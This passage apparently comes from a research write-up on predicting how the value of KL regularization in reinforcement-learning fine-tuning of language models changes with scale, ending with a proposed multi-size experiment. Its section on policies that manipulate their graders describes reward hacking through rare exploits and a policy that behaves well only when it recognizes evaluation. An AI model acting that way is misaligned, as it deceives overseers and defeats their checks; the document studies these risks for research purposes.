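Curve fitting can succeed even when rankings are unstable. A ranking of two methods at one budget shows which method's curve is higher at that point. If the curves cross at a larger budget, the ranking reverses, even if both curves are smooth. To predict the ranking at a larger scale, researchers have to fit a curve to each method's results and extrapolate both.

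The difference between two runs' final scores is also harder to predict than either score alone. Suppose researchers can predict each score to within 2 points, about the margin in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. If the two errors are independent, the predicted difference has a margin of about 2.8 points. That is tolerable when one recipe leads by 10 points, but if a regularizer is worth 3 points, the prediction for V ranges from about 0.2 to 5.8 points.

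Fitting V is also difficult because the formulas work for stable recipes, and the run without a regularizer is often the unstable one. Khatri and colleagues' early baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe based on the original GRPO after about 6,000. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 GPU-hours of such a run would overestimate its final score and so underestimate the value of whatever would have kept it stable.

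The type of reward also matters. The studies by Khatri, Tan and Cheng and their colleagues all used rewards based on checking an answer, which keep the training score close to true quality. There is less evidence that trends are predictable when the reward is imperfect. It comes mainly from the overoptimization curves for small reward models and from Aouad and colleagues' law for preference data. When labels are noisy, the theory behind that law guarantees it only for larger numbers of comparisons, so a trend fitted to a small, noisy dataset may not hold in a large one.

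### Policies that manipulate their graders

Extrapolating from any fitted trend means assuming that larger runs will have the same kinds of errors as smaller ones, differing only in frequency. Gao and colleagues warned that this assumption could fail for their own curves if a policy became capable enough to manipulate its grader.

Small runs can fail to predict large ones because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy writes at least occasionally. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any response that includes a certain complicated trick, and a small model would produce the trick once in a billion responses. In a run of a million responses, the trick has a 0.1% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the reward curve looks the same as it would with a flawless grader, and a sweep of β at this size would show the KL penalty to be worthless or harmful.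 If a larger model produces the trick once in 100,000 responses, it will appear about ten times in a run of the same length, and training can make it more common each time. The small runs would not have indicated at what scale the change would come, because none of their data involved the trick.

Abilities that develop gradually can cause an abrupt change in the value of a regularizer. Small-scale tests are likely to underestimate this value, because they can miss an exploit that larger policies find but seldom overstate one. If a policy could recognize when researchers were evaluating it, it might exploit the training reward but behave well under the gold evaluation, and even full-scale tests would then underestimate the regularizer's value.

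### An experiment to measure the trend

No published experiment measures V over a wide range of policy sizes with well-tuned baselines. Researchers could run one with a single model family, such as the Qwen 2.5 models. They could use results from the 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter models to predict V for the 72-billion-parameter model, then test that prediction. Using one family avoids mixing the effect of size with differences in pretraining data, although the amount of pretraining per parameter would still vary.

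At each size, researchers would train policies without a KL penalty and with six values of the penalty coefficient β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, for instance from 0.001 to 0.3. They would try three learning rates for each setting, because a small learning rate can also keep the policy close to the reference model. If the best β or learning rate fell at the edge of the range, they would extend the range. They would use the same KL estimator in the same place in the code for all runs and report the KL divergence each run reached.

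The whole experiment would run twice. In one version, every policy would train against the same reward model, so any trend in V would come from the policy. In the other, each policy would have a reward model of its own size, trained on the same comparisons, which is closer to what developers do. If V grew in the first version and stayed flat in the second, better reward models would be offsetting larger policies' greater ability to exploit errors.

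A gold reward model would label the comparisons and score the results. It should be larger than the largest proxy and come from a different model family, so that the two share fewer errors. Human raters should also compare a sample of responses at the smallest and largest sizes, to check that the gold scores still match human preferences. The experiment should use the same prompts at every size and report results separately by how well each starting model handled them.

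The unregularized runs must continue until the gold reward has clearly passed its peak, or until they reach a generous limit without peaking. Researchers should calculate V from both the final checkpoint and the best one. Stopping weak settings early would save compute, but it could discard a penalty whose benefit appears only later in training.

After the search, the best penalized and best unpenalized settings would each need five new runs at every size to remove the selection bias. Each repetition should train a new reward model and use it for both policies, so that chance variation in the reward model's training largely cancels out when the policies are compared. The search would take 252 runs and the repetitions another 120. That is about one and a half times the number in Li's study, but many of the runs would use much larger models.

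The main statistic should be the change in V for each tenfold increase in parameters, reported with a confidence interval and the raw scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five repetitions at each of six sizes would estimate this change to within about 1.7 points at 95% confidence. V rose by nearly 6 points per tenfold increase across Ackermann and colleagues' three policies, so the experiment could easily confirm or rule out a trend that steep. Researchers would publish the predicted V for the 72-billion-parameter model before training it. Even if the trend were perfectly straight, the measured value could differ from the prediction by about 3 points by chance.

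A second set of runs could add a known flaw to the reward that takes some skill to exploit, such as one that only a long, correctly written program can trigger. Counting how often each policy exploited the flaw would show whether V rises steadily with model size or jumps once a model can find the flaw.
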